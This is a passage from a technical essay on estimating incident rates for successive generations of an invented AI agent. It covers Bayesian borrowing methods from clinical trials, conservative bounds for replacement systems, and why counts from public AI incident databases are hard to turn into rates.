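Here g is the number of steps since generation 1. Only the deviations ε_g are exchangeable, so the model pulls each generation's estimate towards the trend line rather than the average of all three. When σ is zero, every generation lies exactly on the line, and when σ is very large, each generation's rate is estimated from its own record alone. If σ is 0.5, a generation's rate typically differs from the trend by a factor of about 1.6.

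Three generations can't show how large σ is. The trend has two parameters, which leaves a single quantity to reveal the deviations, the bend in the line:

log 6 − 2 log 3 + log 2 = 0.29

Even if no generation deviated from the trend, Poisson variation would give this bend a standard error of about √(1/12 + 4/9 + 1/2), or 1.01. Deviations would add 6σ² to its variance. The observed bend is smaller than chance would usually produce, so the best estimate of σ is zero. But σ = 0 makes the record only about 1.5 times as probable as σ = 0.5 does, and about 2.5 times as probable as σ = 1 does. A test at the 5% level wouldn't reject σ = 1.8, at which a typical generation's incident rate would be six times the trend or a sixth of it.

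So the prior for σ determines how much the records are pooled, as it generally does in hierarchical models. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, a tutorial on borrowing from earlier clinical trials, say that the prior for the spread between studies deserves the most attention because it controls most of the borrowing.

The choice of σ affects generation 3's interval more than its estimate. With no deviations, the estimate is 1.7 per million (0.6 to 4.8). With σ = 0.5 it is 1.9 (0.5 to 6.7), and with σ = 1 it is 2.0 (0.5 to 7.5), close to what generation 3's own record gives. The effect is larger for generation 4, where setting σ to 0.5 widens the forecast interval from 0.18–4.8 to 0.08–13. The interval widens because the deviations make the slope less certain and generation 4 will have a deviation of its own.

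An analyst can justify a value of σ only with evidence from outside these three records. Records of how much similar products varied between generations would help, if they exist. Without them, she can report results for several values of σ, or use conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the worst result over every prior that fits her beliefs.

### Discounting the old records

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they test a drug in children, who are hard to recruit, after large trials in adults. Many of their methods keep the old data but give it less influence. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) places three of these methods, the power prior, the commensurate prior and a mixture prior, on one scale from full use of the old data to none. Each method has a parameter that sets its position on the scale.

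Chen and colleagues trace the **power prior** to Ibrahim and Chen, who proposed it in 2000. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1, the discount weight. For incident counts, this gives

(λ^y e^(−λE))^w = λ^(wy) e^(−λwE)

which is the likelihood of wy incidents in exposure wE. A weight of 0.5 is therefore the same as crossing out half the old incidents and half the old hours. Generations 1 and 2 together had 21 incidents in 5 million hours, so generation 3's estimate is

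(21w + 2) / (5w + 1)

A weight of 0.5 gives 12.5 incidents in 3.5 million hours, or 3.6 per million (1.9 to 5.8). A weight of 0.1 gives 4.1 incidents in 1.5 million hours, or 2.7 per million (0.8 to 5.9).

As Chen and colleagues show, each old data set can have its own weight. Halving the weight with every generation, as the state-space model does with every period, gives generation 2 a weight of 0.5 and generation 1 a weight of 0.25. The estimate is then 9.5 incidents in 3 million hours, or 3.2 per million (1.5 to 5.5). Other methods weight records by how similar they are instead of how old they are. Yuan, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies*, point out that most methods for side-effect rates borrow equally from all past trials. Their method groups patients by features such as drug, dose and age, and borrows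 more within a group. They use medical knowledge to set the importance of each feature, so the method still requires judgement, but of a kind that an expert can discuss.

A discount weight reduces the influence of older records but doesn't adjust them for later safety improvements. Both older generations had higher incident rates than generation 3, so no choice of weights can bring the estimate below generation 3's rate of 2.0. A power prior can't produce the trend model's estimate of 1.7 because it doesn't model improvement across generations.

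There is also no obvious way to choose the weight. *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that the analyst must fix it in advance, and that a wrong choice can bias the estimate and produce too many false positives. The normalised power prior treats the weight as unknown and estimates it from how well the old and new records agree. For the invented agent, the probability that generation 3 has exactly two incidents is 13.9% if the old records have full weight, 14.4% with a weight of 0.5, 14.9% with 0.2 and 14.4% with 0.1. The best-fitting weight is 0.2, which gives an estimate of 3.1, but generation 3's two incidents are too few to distinguish it from the others.

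A **commensurate prior** puts the doubt in a different place. It keeps the old estimate at full strength and assumes that the new parameter differs from it by a random amount. In the notation used for the trend,

log λ_new is normal with mean log λ_old and standard deviation s

The old rate is 21/5, or 4.2 per million. If s is 0.5, generation 3's estimate is 3.2 per million (1.3 to 6.1), and if s is 1, it is 2.6. An engineer may find s easier to discuss than a discount weight, since it describes how much a new version's rate tends to change. The analyst can also estimate s from the data, but *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) warns that a commensurate prior often needs many studies before it reliably borrows the right amount. The prior is centred on no change, but the analyst could centre it on an improvement if she had grounds to expect one.

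A **robust mixture prior** allows for the possibility that the old record isn't relevant. Suppose the analyst gives a 50% probability to its being relevant. If it is, her prior uses all 21 incidents in 5 million hours. If it isn't, her prior carries only the weight of a single incident at the same average rate. Two incidents in a million hours have a probability of 13.9% in the first case and 12.5% in the second, so the probability that the old record is relevant rises to 53%. The combined estimate is 3.2 per million hours (0.7 to 5.6).

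The mixture gives the old evidence less weight when the new record looks very different. If generation 3 had no incidents in its million hours, the probability of relevance would fall to 10% and the estimate to 1.1. But if the true rate were 3 per million, a clean record would still happen 5% of the time, and the mixture would mostly discard the old evidence when the analyst needed it to correct for a lucky run. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) makes a similar point about power priors that adapt to the data, which can give misleading results when the new data are unusual.

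### When old and new records conflict

Statisticians mostly study these methods by simulation, because they know the true answer only when they simulate the data. In *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025), Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues simulated trials in children that borrow from adult trials, based on six real drugs. In one scenario, the drug works as well in children as the adult trials suggested. In another, it has no effect in children, so the records conflict. The table gives medians across their settings, with squared error relative to an analysis of the children's data alone.

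| Method | Squared error if records agree | Squared error if they conflict | Coverage of 95% intervals if they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Complete pooling | 0.08 | 2.66 | 4% |
| Power prior, fixed weight | 0.20 | 1.78 | 55% |
| Power prior, learned weight | 0.23 | 1.58 | 78% |
| Pool unless a test finds a difference | 0.59 | 1.29 | 78% |
| Robust mixture prior | 0.27 | 1.35 | 88% |
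| Commensurate prior | 0.69 | 0.98 | 94% |

Complete pooling is the best method when the records agree and by far the worst when they conflict. It would also lead to approval of an ineffective drug 96% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. Pooling only when a test finds no difference loses much of the benefit and still produces intervals that exclude the true value more than a fifth of the time. Fauvel and colleagues conclude that such test-then-pool procedures often performed poorly.

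The commensurate prior looks safest, largely because it borrowed little from the old data. In one case study, it borrowed the equivalent of about 23 patients per arm from an adult trial with more than 230. Its safety also depended on the prior chosen for the size of the difference between the old and new data. With the vaguest such prior, its squared error reached about 2.5 times that of an estimate from the new data alone.

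For most methods, borrowing reduced the squared error only while the true difference between old and new was below about 1.5 standard errors of the new estimate. With two incidents, the estimated log rate has a standard error of about 0.7, so 1.5 standard errors corresponds to a threefold difference in rates. Taken at face value, this favours borrowing from an earlier generation even if its rate was twice as high. But the simulated trials had far more data than two incidents, so the threshold is only a rough guide. The interval can also be unreliable even when borrowing reduces the average error, because coverage fell below 90% at a similar or smaller difference for all but the commensurate priors. The new trial could hardly detect a difference of that size, so the analyst can't tell from her own data whether the true difference is small enough for borrowing to be safe.

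Borrowing data added little power to show that a drug works. Fauvel and colleagues compared each method with a test of the new data alone that had the same false-positive rate, and 94% of the differences in power were below one percentage point. Most of the apparent gain came from accepting more false positives. For incident rates, this suggests that old records can improve an estimate but are a poor way to show that a new system meets a safety target, unless there are independent reasons to think the records are relevant.

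*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about pooling for animal experiments, including those with rare tumours. In its simulations, complete pooling usually inflated the false-positive rate the most, even when old and new animals had the same underlying risk. With enough drift, the rate could approach 100% for pooling and for priors without a robust component. Robust priors kept the rate satisfactory when the old and new data did not conflict, but only for outcomes that affected at least 10% of animals, and incidents are much rarer than that.

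Even with a robust component, the false-positive rate can reach 100% when the conflict is large enough, as *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (2025) shows for one common choice of vague component. A component with heavier tails avoids this. *Externally Controlled Trials* argues that such a mixture isn't truly adaptive, since it is a fixed prior with heavy tails.

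If a new generation is better than its predecessors, borrowing from their records makes it look worse than it is, and the operator may be more careful than necessary. Borrowing is dangerous when the new generation is worse, because it then looks safer than it is. Suppose generation 3 had eight incidents in its million hours instead of two. Its own record would give a rate of 8 per million (3.5 to 15.8), well above the earlier generations. Complete pooling would give 4.8 (3.2 to 6.9), so even the upper limit would be below the observed rate. The homogeneity test would not reject equal rates, since p would be 0.09.

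The other methods would also make the deterioration look smaller. The estimate would be 6.7 with a discount weight of 0.1, 6.0 with partial pooling and 5.2 with a log-linear trend. The robust mixture would also give 6.0. Its probability that the old record is relevant would rise from 50% to 54%, because the vague component spreads its probability so widely that it predicts eight incidents slightly less well than the old record does. An analyst who borrows from older records should therefore always report the new generation's own estimate as well, so that readers can see any deterioration.

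### Estimates for generation 3

The table collects the estimates from the original records, in incidents per million agent-hours. The intervals for the two trend models are approximate.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 3 alone | 2.0 | 0.24 to 7.2 | Older generations are irrelevant |
| Complete pooling | 3.8 | 2.4 to 5.8 | All three generations have the same rate |
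| Partial pooling, population worth 4 events in 1 million hours | 3.0 | 1.1 to 5.8 | Rates differ, but nobody could have guessed their order |
| Partial pooling, population estimated from the records | 3.6 | 2.5 to 4.9 | As above, and three generations reveal the population |
| Log-linear trend | 1.7 | 0.6 to 4.8 | Each generation changes the rate by the same percentage |
| Trend with deviations, σ = 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 to 6.7 | Generations typically differ from the trend by a factor of 1.6 |
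| Discount weight 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.9 to 5.8 | An old hour is worth half a new one |
| Discount weight 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.8 to 5.9 | An old hour is worth a tenth of a new one |
| Weights 0.5 and 0.25 for generations 2 and 1 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 5.5 | Evidence loses half its value with each generation |
| Commensurate prior, s = 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 to 6.1 | Generation 3 typically differs from the old average by a factor of 1.6, in either direction |
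| Robust mixture prior | 3.2 | 0.7 to 5.6 | The old record is either fully relevant or almost irrelevant |

The two trend models give the lowest estimates because only they use the order of the generations to project an improvement. If the analyst has independent evidence of improvement, such as a list of faults that the manufacturer fixed, the trend models fit what she knows better than the other methods that borrow data across generations. Their upper limits are still 4.8 and 6.7 per million, so she could not use any of these methods to assure an operator that generation 3's rate is below 4 per million.

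More operating hours for generation 3 would remove most of the disagreement between the methods. If it ran for 10 million hours with 20 incidents, its own estimate would still be 2.0 incidents per million hours. The log-linear trend would give 1.9, partial pooling with the same population would give 2.2, and a discount weight of 0.5 would give 2.4. The estimate from complete pooling would fall to 2.7.

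## What follows if the new version is only believed to be no worse?

Sometimes there is only one earlier system, so the analyst can't fit a trend and has only an engineering argument that the replacement is at least as safe. Regulators often accept such arguments. The US Food and Drug Administration clears new medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that a change leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give both examples but knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on the belief that the new system is no worse. An analyst who does so can derive a simple bound.

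### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the analyst has confidence c that the old system's incident rate is below a target, and confidence φ that the new system's rate is no higher than the old one's. If both beliefs are true, the new rate is below the target as well. The chance that at least one of them is false is at most (1 − c) + (1 − φ), so

confidence that the new system meets the target ≥ c + φ − 1

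If we hold each belief with 0.95 confidence, the chance that both are true is at least 0.90, however the two doubts are related. If the doubts were independent, the chance would be 0.9025, only slightly above this bound.

Each further replacement lowers the bound by whatever doubt remains about whether the new version is no worse than the last. If that doubt is 0.05 each time, the bound is 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80 after three replacements and zero after nineteen. A manufacturer who compares each version only with the one before it therefore loses assurance at every step, even if every comparison is convincing.

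Generation 3 of the invented AI agent had two incidents in a million hours. With a flat prior (a Gamma distribution with a = 1 and b = 0), the analyst is 95% confident that generation 3's rate is below 6.3 per million hours. If she is also 95% confident, knowing that record, that generation 4 is no worse, she can be at least 90% confident that generation 4's rate is below 6.3 per million hours.

The second 95% can't come from the incident counts. With the same flat prior for each generation, the records give a 94% probability that generation 2 was safer than generation 1, but only 61% that generation 3 was safer than generation 2. A version that has not yet run has no counts.

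### The worst prior that fits the beliefs

The simple bound makes no use of generation 4's own operation. Bayesian updating would, but it needs a prior, and the analyst knows too little to choose one. Conservative Bayesian inference, which dates from 2011 according to Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, lets her avoid the choice:

1. She states the few beliefs she can defend. Here she is at least 90% confident that generation 4's rate is no more than 6.3 per million.
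2. She considers every prior that is consistent with those beliefs.
3. She updates each of them with the new record.
4. She reports the least favourable result.

There are infinitely many such priors, but the worst one usually puts all its probability on a few points, which makes it possible to find. Suppose the operator wants to know whether generation 4's rate is below 10 per million, and the agent has run for N million hours without an incident. The worst prior puts 90% on exactly 6.3, because that is the rate within her belief that makes a clean record least likely. It puts the other 10% just above 10, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. After the update, the two probabilities are in the ratio

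0.9 e^(−6.3N) to 0.1 e^(−10N)

After 200,000 hours without an incident, her confidence rises from 90% to 95%, and after 500,000 it reaches 98%. Any other prior that fits her belief would give her at least as much confidence.

If the operator asks whether the rate is at most 6.3, instead of at most 10, incident-free hours don't raise her confidence above 90%. The worst-case prior then puts 90% probability on a rate of 6.3 and 10% on a rate barely above it, and no record could distinguish the two.

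### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Littlewood and colleagues studied safety systems that act only when needed, such as reactor shutdown software. The natural measure for these systems is the probability of failure on demand. Littlewood and colleagues assume that the old and new systems do the same job in the same environment, that the test demands are independent and typical of real use, and that the new system passes all n of them. The analyst has confidence c that the old system's failure probability is at most p, and confidence φ that the new one is no worse. She has no other beliefs about the new system. Littlewood and colleagues then ask how high the new system's expected failure probability could be.

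Write q for c + φ − 1. The worst prior puts probability q on p and the rest on some higher value z, which gives

expected failure probability ≤ [q p(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − q) z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [q(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − z)ⁿ]

where z is whatever value makes the right-hand side largest. Before any tests z is 1, which describes a system that always fails. Such a system would not pass even one test, so z falls as the tests accumulate.

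The table gives the bound when the analyst is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

| Tests passed | Bound if φ = 0.9 | Bound if φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

With φ at 0.9, ten tests reduce the bound by a factor of about 20, because most of the bound came from the possibility that the new system hardly works at all. But no number of tests can bring the bound below 0.001. The analyst believes that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001 and that the new one's is no higher, and the worst prior makes both probabilities exactly 0.001.

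To get a smaller bound, she has to say how likely it is that the old system was much better than 0.001. Suppose she can defend a 50% probability that the old system had no faults. With φ at 0.9, the bound after 10,000 tests falls to 0.000037, and it keeps falling as the new system passes more tests.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that even an analyst who is certain the new system is no worse should not use her distribution for the old system's failure probability as the prior for the new one. This choice seems cautious because it is the worst case before testing, but it is too optimistic after successful tests.

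Suppose, for example, that the old system fails either once in 10,000 demands or once in 10, with equal probability. If the new system has the same distribution, 100 successful tests practically rule out the bad case, and the expected failure probability is about 0.0001. Now suppose instead that the developers improved the bad case to one failure in 100 and left the good case alone. The new system is then certainly no worse than the old. Yet a system that fails once in 100 demands passes 100 tests 37% of the time, so after 100 successful tests there is still a 27% chance that the new system is the bad case. The expected failure probability is 0.0028, 27 times as high as without the improvement, because the improvement makes a bad system harder to detect by testing.

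The difference is smaller in Littlewood and colleagues' own examples. In one, the worst-case expected failure probability after 100,000 successful tests is 26 in a million, while the shortcut would give 9 in a million.

### When more old evidence lowers confidence

The result for replacements uses the old system's record only through the analyst's belief about that system. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) directly includes the failure-free operation of both systems. It also extends the argument to a single system that moves to a new environment. The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao consider this too strict, because a small change makes old evidence less relevant but not worthless.

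In one of their examples, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to use it in another. Its engineering goal is one fatal event per 10 billion miles, and it is 90% confident that the car meets this goal in each city. It is also 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first. It wants to be 95% confident that the rate in the second city is below one per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers. Their formula gives the number of fatality-free miles that the car needs there:

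| Fatality-free miles in the first city | Fatality-free miles needed in the second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

Without any evidence or beliefs about the first city, the company would need to drive 75.5 million miles. The first city's record can reduce this by more than three quarters, but a very long record increases the driving needed.

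This strange result comes from the worst prior, which includes a 5% chance that the car is almost perfect in the first city but just misses the requirement in the second. A car that only just met its goal would have a 37% chance of driving 10 billion miles without a fatality, while an almost perfect car would be practically certain to. The long record therefore makes it more likely that the car is almost perfect in the first city, and so more likely that it misses the requirement in the second. The worst prior also explains the first row, because it includes a 5% chance that the car fails on every mile in the first city but still meets its goal in the second. One mile without a failure rules this out, which lowers the probability that the car is safe in the second city.

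The problem goes away if the company holds a stronger belief, that the car has a 95% chance of being at least as safe in the second city, however safe it is in the first. Salako and colleagues prove that clean driving in the first city then leaves φ at 95%. The company's confidence about the second city is at least φ times its confidence about the first, so 10 billion clean miles in the first would give it practically 95% confidence about the second before the car had driven there. The two beliefs sound almost the same, and in the standard form of a safety argument nobody would have to say which one they held.

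### What supports the claim of improvement?

Salako and colleagues describe several grounds for believing that a new system is no worse than the old one, each with a weakness. A company may have built the new system with better methods, which is a reason to expect better products in general, but this one could be an unusually poor result. If engineers add an independent safety monitor that can only step in to prevent harm, the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too. The argument for φ is then strong whatever the old failure rate was, though the monitor could still interfere with something else.

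Bug fixes are weaker grounds for believing that the new version is no worse, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Suppose a system has 3 incidents per million hours, one of which comes from a known fault. The fix removes that fault but has a 10% chance of introducing another, so φ is at least 0.90. If the new fault would cause 20 incidents per million hours on average, the expected rate after the fix is 2 + 0.1 × 20, or 4 per million. The new version is probably safer, but its expected rate is a third higher. The analyst therefore needs evidence of how much worse the new version could be, which φ doesn't measure.

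The chance that a fix helps may also depend on how good the system already was. When a system has few faults, engineers have little to remove, but each change can still add a fault. For software that is already very reliable, it is therefore hard to defend the stronger belief in the self-driving example, that improvement is equally likely however good the old system was.

Littlewood and colleagues suggest that φ = 0.5 is a cautious value for bug fixes, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. But with c at 0.95, the simple bound is then only 0.45. Past replacements could support a higher φ. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of replacements make a system worse, an analyst would need 59 in a row that didn't raise the incident rate. When incidents are rare, she usually can't know whether the rate rose, as the 61% for generation 3 illustrates.

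A replacement can also be worse because people use it differently. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused the inertial platform (part of the guidance system) from Ariane 4. Engineers wrongly believed that the new rocket would be no more demanding for the platform. The platform had not changed and its good record on Ariane 4 was accurate, but that record was no longer relevant.

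Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, try to base φ on measured conditions. In their example, a self-driving car has driven in a city in winter and will continue in summer. Difficult situations, such as rain or poor light, make up 14% of what it meets in winter and 9% in summer, so they set φ at 0.9. The measurements are relevant, but choosing 0.9 from them is a judgement.

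It also assumes that ordinary situations are no more dangerous in summer than in winter. Suppose the car fails in 1 in 1,000 difficult situations and 1 in 100,000 ordinary ones. Its overall failure probability then falls by a third between winter and summer. But if crowded summer streets made failures in ordinary situations ten times as likely, the overall failure probability would rise by about a fifth, even with fewer difficult situations.

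### Faultless systems, failures and fixes

A belief that the old system may have had no faults removes the floor under the bound, so the source of that belief matters. Littlewood and colleagues mention a method that Xingyu Zhao and others published in 2018, which uses the operating record of earlier products in the same line to estimate the probability that a new one is fault-free. Evidence from outside the new system is necessary because a faulty system might fail so rarely that it would pass any number of tests, so tests alone can't raise the worst-case probability that it has no faults. For the same reason, a clean record doesn't prove that any of the earlier products was faultless. As with any pooling of records, the analyst also has to argue that the new product belongs with the old ones.

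Most of the results so far assume no failures, and a single failure proves that a system has a fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution that allows for failures. The analyst divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges and states how likely each range is. The solution gives the lowest probability that the system will handle its next m demands without failure, over all priors that fit what the analyst stated. Earlier researchers had solved many special cases by methods that seemed unrelated.

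They compare this with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For the worst prior, they keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The table shows how many demands the system must face in total to support a 99% probability that it will handle the next 46.

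| Failures so far | Uniform prior | Worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

When no failures are observed, the worst prior requires ten times as many demands, even though both analysts assign the same probability to each of the three ranges. The extra demands are needed because the way the probability is spread within each range is unknown.

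The table also helps in deciding what to do after a repair. Discarding the record and starting again is less cautious than it may seem, because it discards the evidence that the developers let a fault through. Suppose the system fails on demand 4,000 and engineers repair the fault. Under the uniform prior, starting again requires 4,602 clean demands after the repair, while keeping the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing requires 5,229. Salako and Muhammad credit this point to a 1997 paper by Bev Littlewood and David Wright. Assuming that the repair changed nothing still isn't the worst case, because the repair may have made the system less reliable.

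All these calculations also depend on the model of how failures occur. If failures cluster, a long run without failures is weaker evidence than it seems. A system that fails on 1% of independent demands would pass 1,000 tests about once in 23,000 attempts. If its demands were so strongly linked that they all succeeded or all failed together, it would pass 99% of the time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They propose that the analyst state how much she doubts the assumption and include that doubt among her beliefs, though the worst case then covers only the doubts she has included.

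### Are the worst priors too pessimistic?

Few people would believe that a car's near perfection in one city signals danger in the next, so it is fair to object that a conclusion based on such a prior represents nobody's opinion and may require far more testing than is reasonable. Salako and colleagues raise this objection themselves and expect readers to find the belief unreasonable.

They reply that the analyst's stated beliefs did not exclude the absurd prior. She may have left out something she knows, in which case she should add it and recalculate, or she may have made a mistake in turning her evidence into beliefs. The prior may also be an extreme version of something plausible, and then she can't dismiss it just because she dislikes the result. Salako and Muhammad give a similar answer when the worst-case probability of future success is zero. This happens whenever the system has failed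 at least once and the analyst has divided the possible failure probabilities into only two ranges, however many demands the system has handled correctly. In their view, the zero means that her beliefs are too weak to rule out a terrible system. As she adds more detail to them, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

The reply works well for finding gaps in an argument. The absurd prior revealed the difference between the two beliefs about the second city. The reply is less convincing as a defence of the numbers. An analyst who adds beliefs until the result looks reasonable is partly choosing the result, and she may stop as soon as it meets her target. Salako and colleagues call it unethical to pick whichever form of belief gives the most favourable answer, but only the analyst's own discipline or a reviewer can prevent it.

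Littlewood and colleagues accept that the bounds will sometimes be too conservative to use directly in a safety case, but suggest using them to check more optimistic methods. Suppose there is 99% confidence that the old version meets a target, and another method gives 98% confidence that the new version meets it, before the new version has run. φ would have to be 0.99 for the simple bound to guarantee 98%. If nobody can defend that value, the 98% must rest on some other assumption, and whoever reports the figure should be able to name that assumption.

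Another response is to limit the possible harm while the evidence is weak. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one such proposal, confidence bootstrapping, by Peter Bishop and colleagues. An operator deploys a vehicle in stages and uses conservative Bayesian inference to bound the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period. Safe operation in one stage then supports a longer or larger next stage. The operator doesn't have to prove the vehicle's lifetime safety before it first drives, but the early stages still expose some people to a risk that the evidence can't yet rule out.

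## Can public records of AI incidents be turned into rates?

The methods so far need a count of incidents and a matching amount of exposure. For most AI systems the public record has only counts, and only of the incidents that somebody reported. If each incident has the same independent chance p of reaching the record, the recorded incidents also follow a Poisson process, and

expected records = λ × E × p

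where λ is the incident rate and E is the exposure. The likelihood depends only on the product of the three. More records will narrow the range for the product, but they can't show how to divide it.

Suppose the number of records rises by 70% in a year. If reporting stayed the same and the use of AI tripled, the incident rate fell by 43%; if use grew by only 20%, the rate rose by 42%. The increase could also come entirely from journalists covering 70% more of the incidents, with no change in use or in the rate. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that these explanations call for very different policies.

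The unit of exposure is also a choice. Santoro suggests that in medicine it could be each output of an AI model, each decision a clinician makes with the model's advice, or each patient visit during which the model is running. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so these units give very different rates.

### What the databases count

Two large public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from the news. People submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. It held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). RockCyber, a security website, cites Stanford University's annual AI Index for the figures of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

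The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the AI incidents and hazards. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) puts the monitor's yearly totals at about 2,700 records in 2024, 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monitor's website, OECD's *AIM*, listed about 19,565 records in early December 2026, roughly 550 more than the OECD total three weeks earlier, or 28 a day.

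Many of these records describe no harm. Of the 14,530 that Mengesha and colleagues found in mid-2026, 5,312 were hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The December list includes a talk about deepfakes that the Greek prime minister gave to students and a warning from Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity. The total goes up if more public figures give such warnings.

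The monitor also counts some events several times. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about the same event can become a new record. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 8 matching records from 2024 and 77 from 2025. They then removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, which left one case from 2024 and three from 2025. This reduced the increase from almost tenfold to threefold, and the threefold figure is based on four cases.

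The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but 84% of its submissions come from 123 named people. If a few of them lose interest or set up a keyword alert, the probability that an incident gets reported changes.

The OECD also tracks incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. Using a share adjusts for the growth of AI coverage, but the amount of news is a poor measure of how much people use AI. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the records into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which can also mislead. If deepfakes went from 100 of 500 records to 150 of 1,000, their share would fall from 20% to 15% even though the number of deepfake records rose by half.

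Forecasts fitted to raw counts have the same limits as the counts. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) extends the OECD's monthly counts to 2030. The counts pass 2,500 a month in the worst case, reach about 1,000 in the middle case, and fall below their 2024 level in the best case. A regulator could use such a forecast to plan how many staff it needs to read every report, which is close to the paper's purpose. Forecasting risk would require separate forecasts of the rate, the exposure and the reporting probability.

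The counts also seem to have changed since then. In the data that Cebrian and colleagues used, one month in early 2024 had 844 records, but the World Internet Conference's total for 2024 averages 225 a month. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the OECD changed how it selects or groups articles. If it did, the forecast projects counts made by a method no longer in use.

### Errors in automated classification

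Tracking one kind of incident over time requires sorting the records, and language models now do much of this work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. It measured agreement with a form of kappa, a score that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two experts scored only 0.31 with each other on the severity of harm, and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Several models did as well as the experts on severity, but that is a low standard because the experts agreed so little with each other.

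On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models agreed with the experts' joint verdict less often than expected by chance. The researchers then rewrote the instructions, and the best model matched the level of human agreement on all five classification schemes. But they tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them, so the result probably overstates the model's performance. They plan a larger study with incidents held back for testing.

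Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of risk, most of them security risks, and then checked samples by hand. In the best categories 93% of the labels were right, and in the worst only 13%. An analyst who knows these error rates can correct a count:

true count = labelled count × precision / recall

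Precision is the share of labelled incidents that belong in the category, and recall is the share of the category's incidents that the models labelled correctly. If the models label 100 incidents with 13% precision and 50% recall, 13 labels are correct and these make up half of the category's incidents, so the estimated total is 26. Precision and recall are also uncertain. For one category, Lambros and Wilson had only one checked label, so the 90% interval for its precision ran from 3% to 78%. Their statistical model includes this uncertainty in the final estimates.

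A classifier can also create a false trend even if it doesn't change. Suppose it finds all 50 true cases each year and wrongly adds 1% of all other incidents. In a year with 1,000 other incidents, it reports 60 cases. If there are 3,000 others the next year, it reports 80. The category seems to have grown by a third because the rest of the database grew.

### Self-driving cars in the news and in official reports

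Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to correct the AI Incident Database for the main distortions. They borrowed from epidemiologists, who also work with late and incomplete reports. Their method has three steps:

1. **Delay.** They estimate how long incidents take to reach the record and scale up recent counts to allow for those still to come.
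2. **Exposure.** They divide by a measure of use, or by a proxy (a stand-in) when nobody has measured use directly.
3. **Media attention.** They use Google search volumes to remove increases that come from publicity.

They then assign each month to one of six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated. The phases are meant to guide policy, from monitoring of a rare problem to audits of an established one. The cut-offs are relative to each harm's own average, so a harm that has always been very common could look ordinary.

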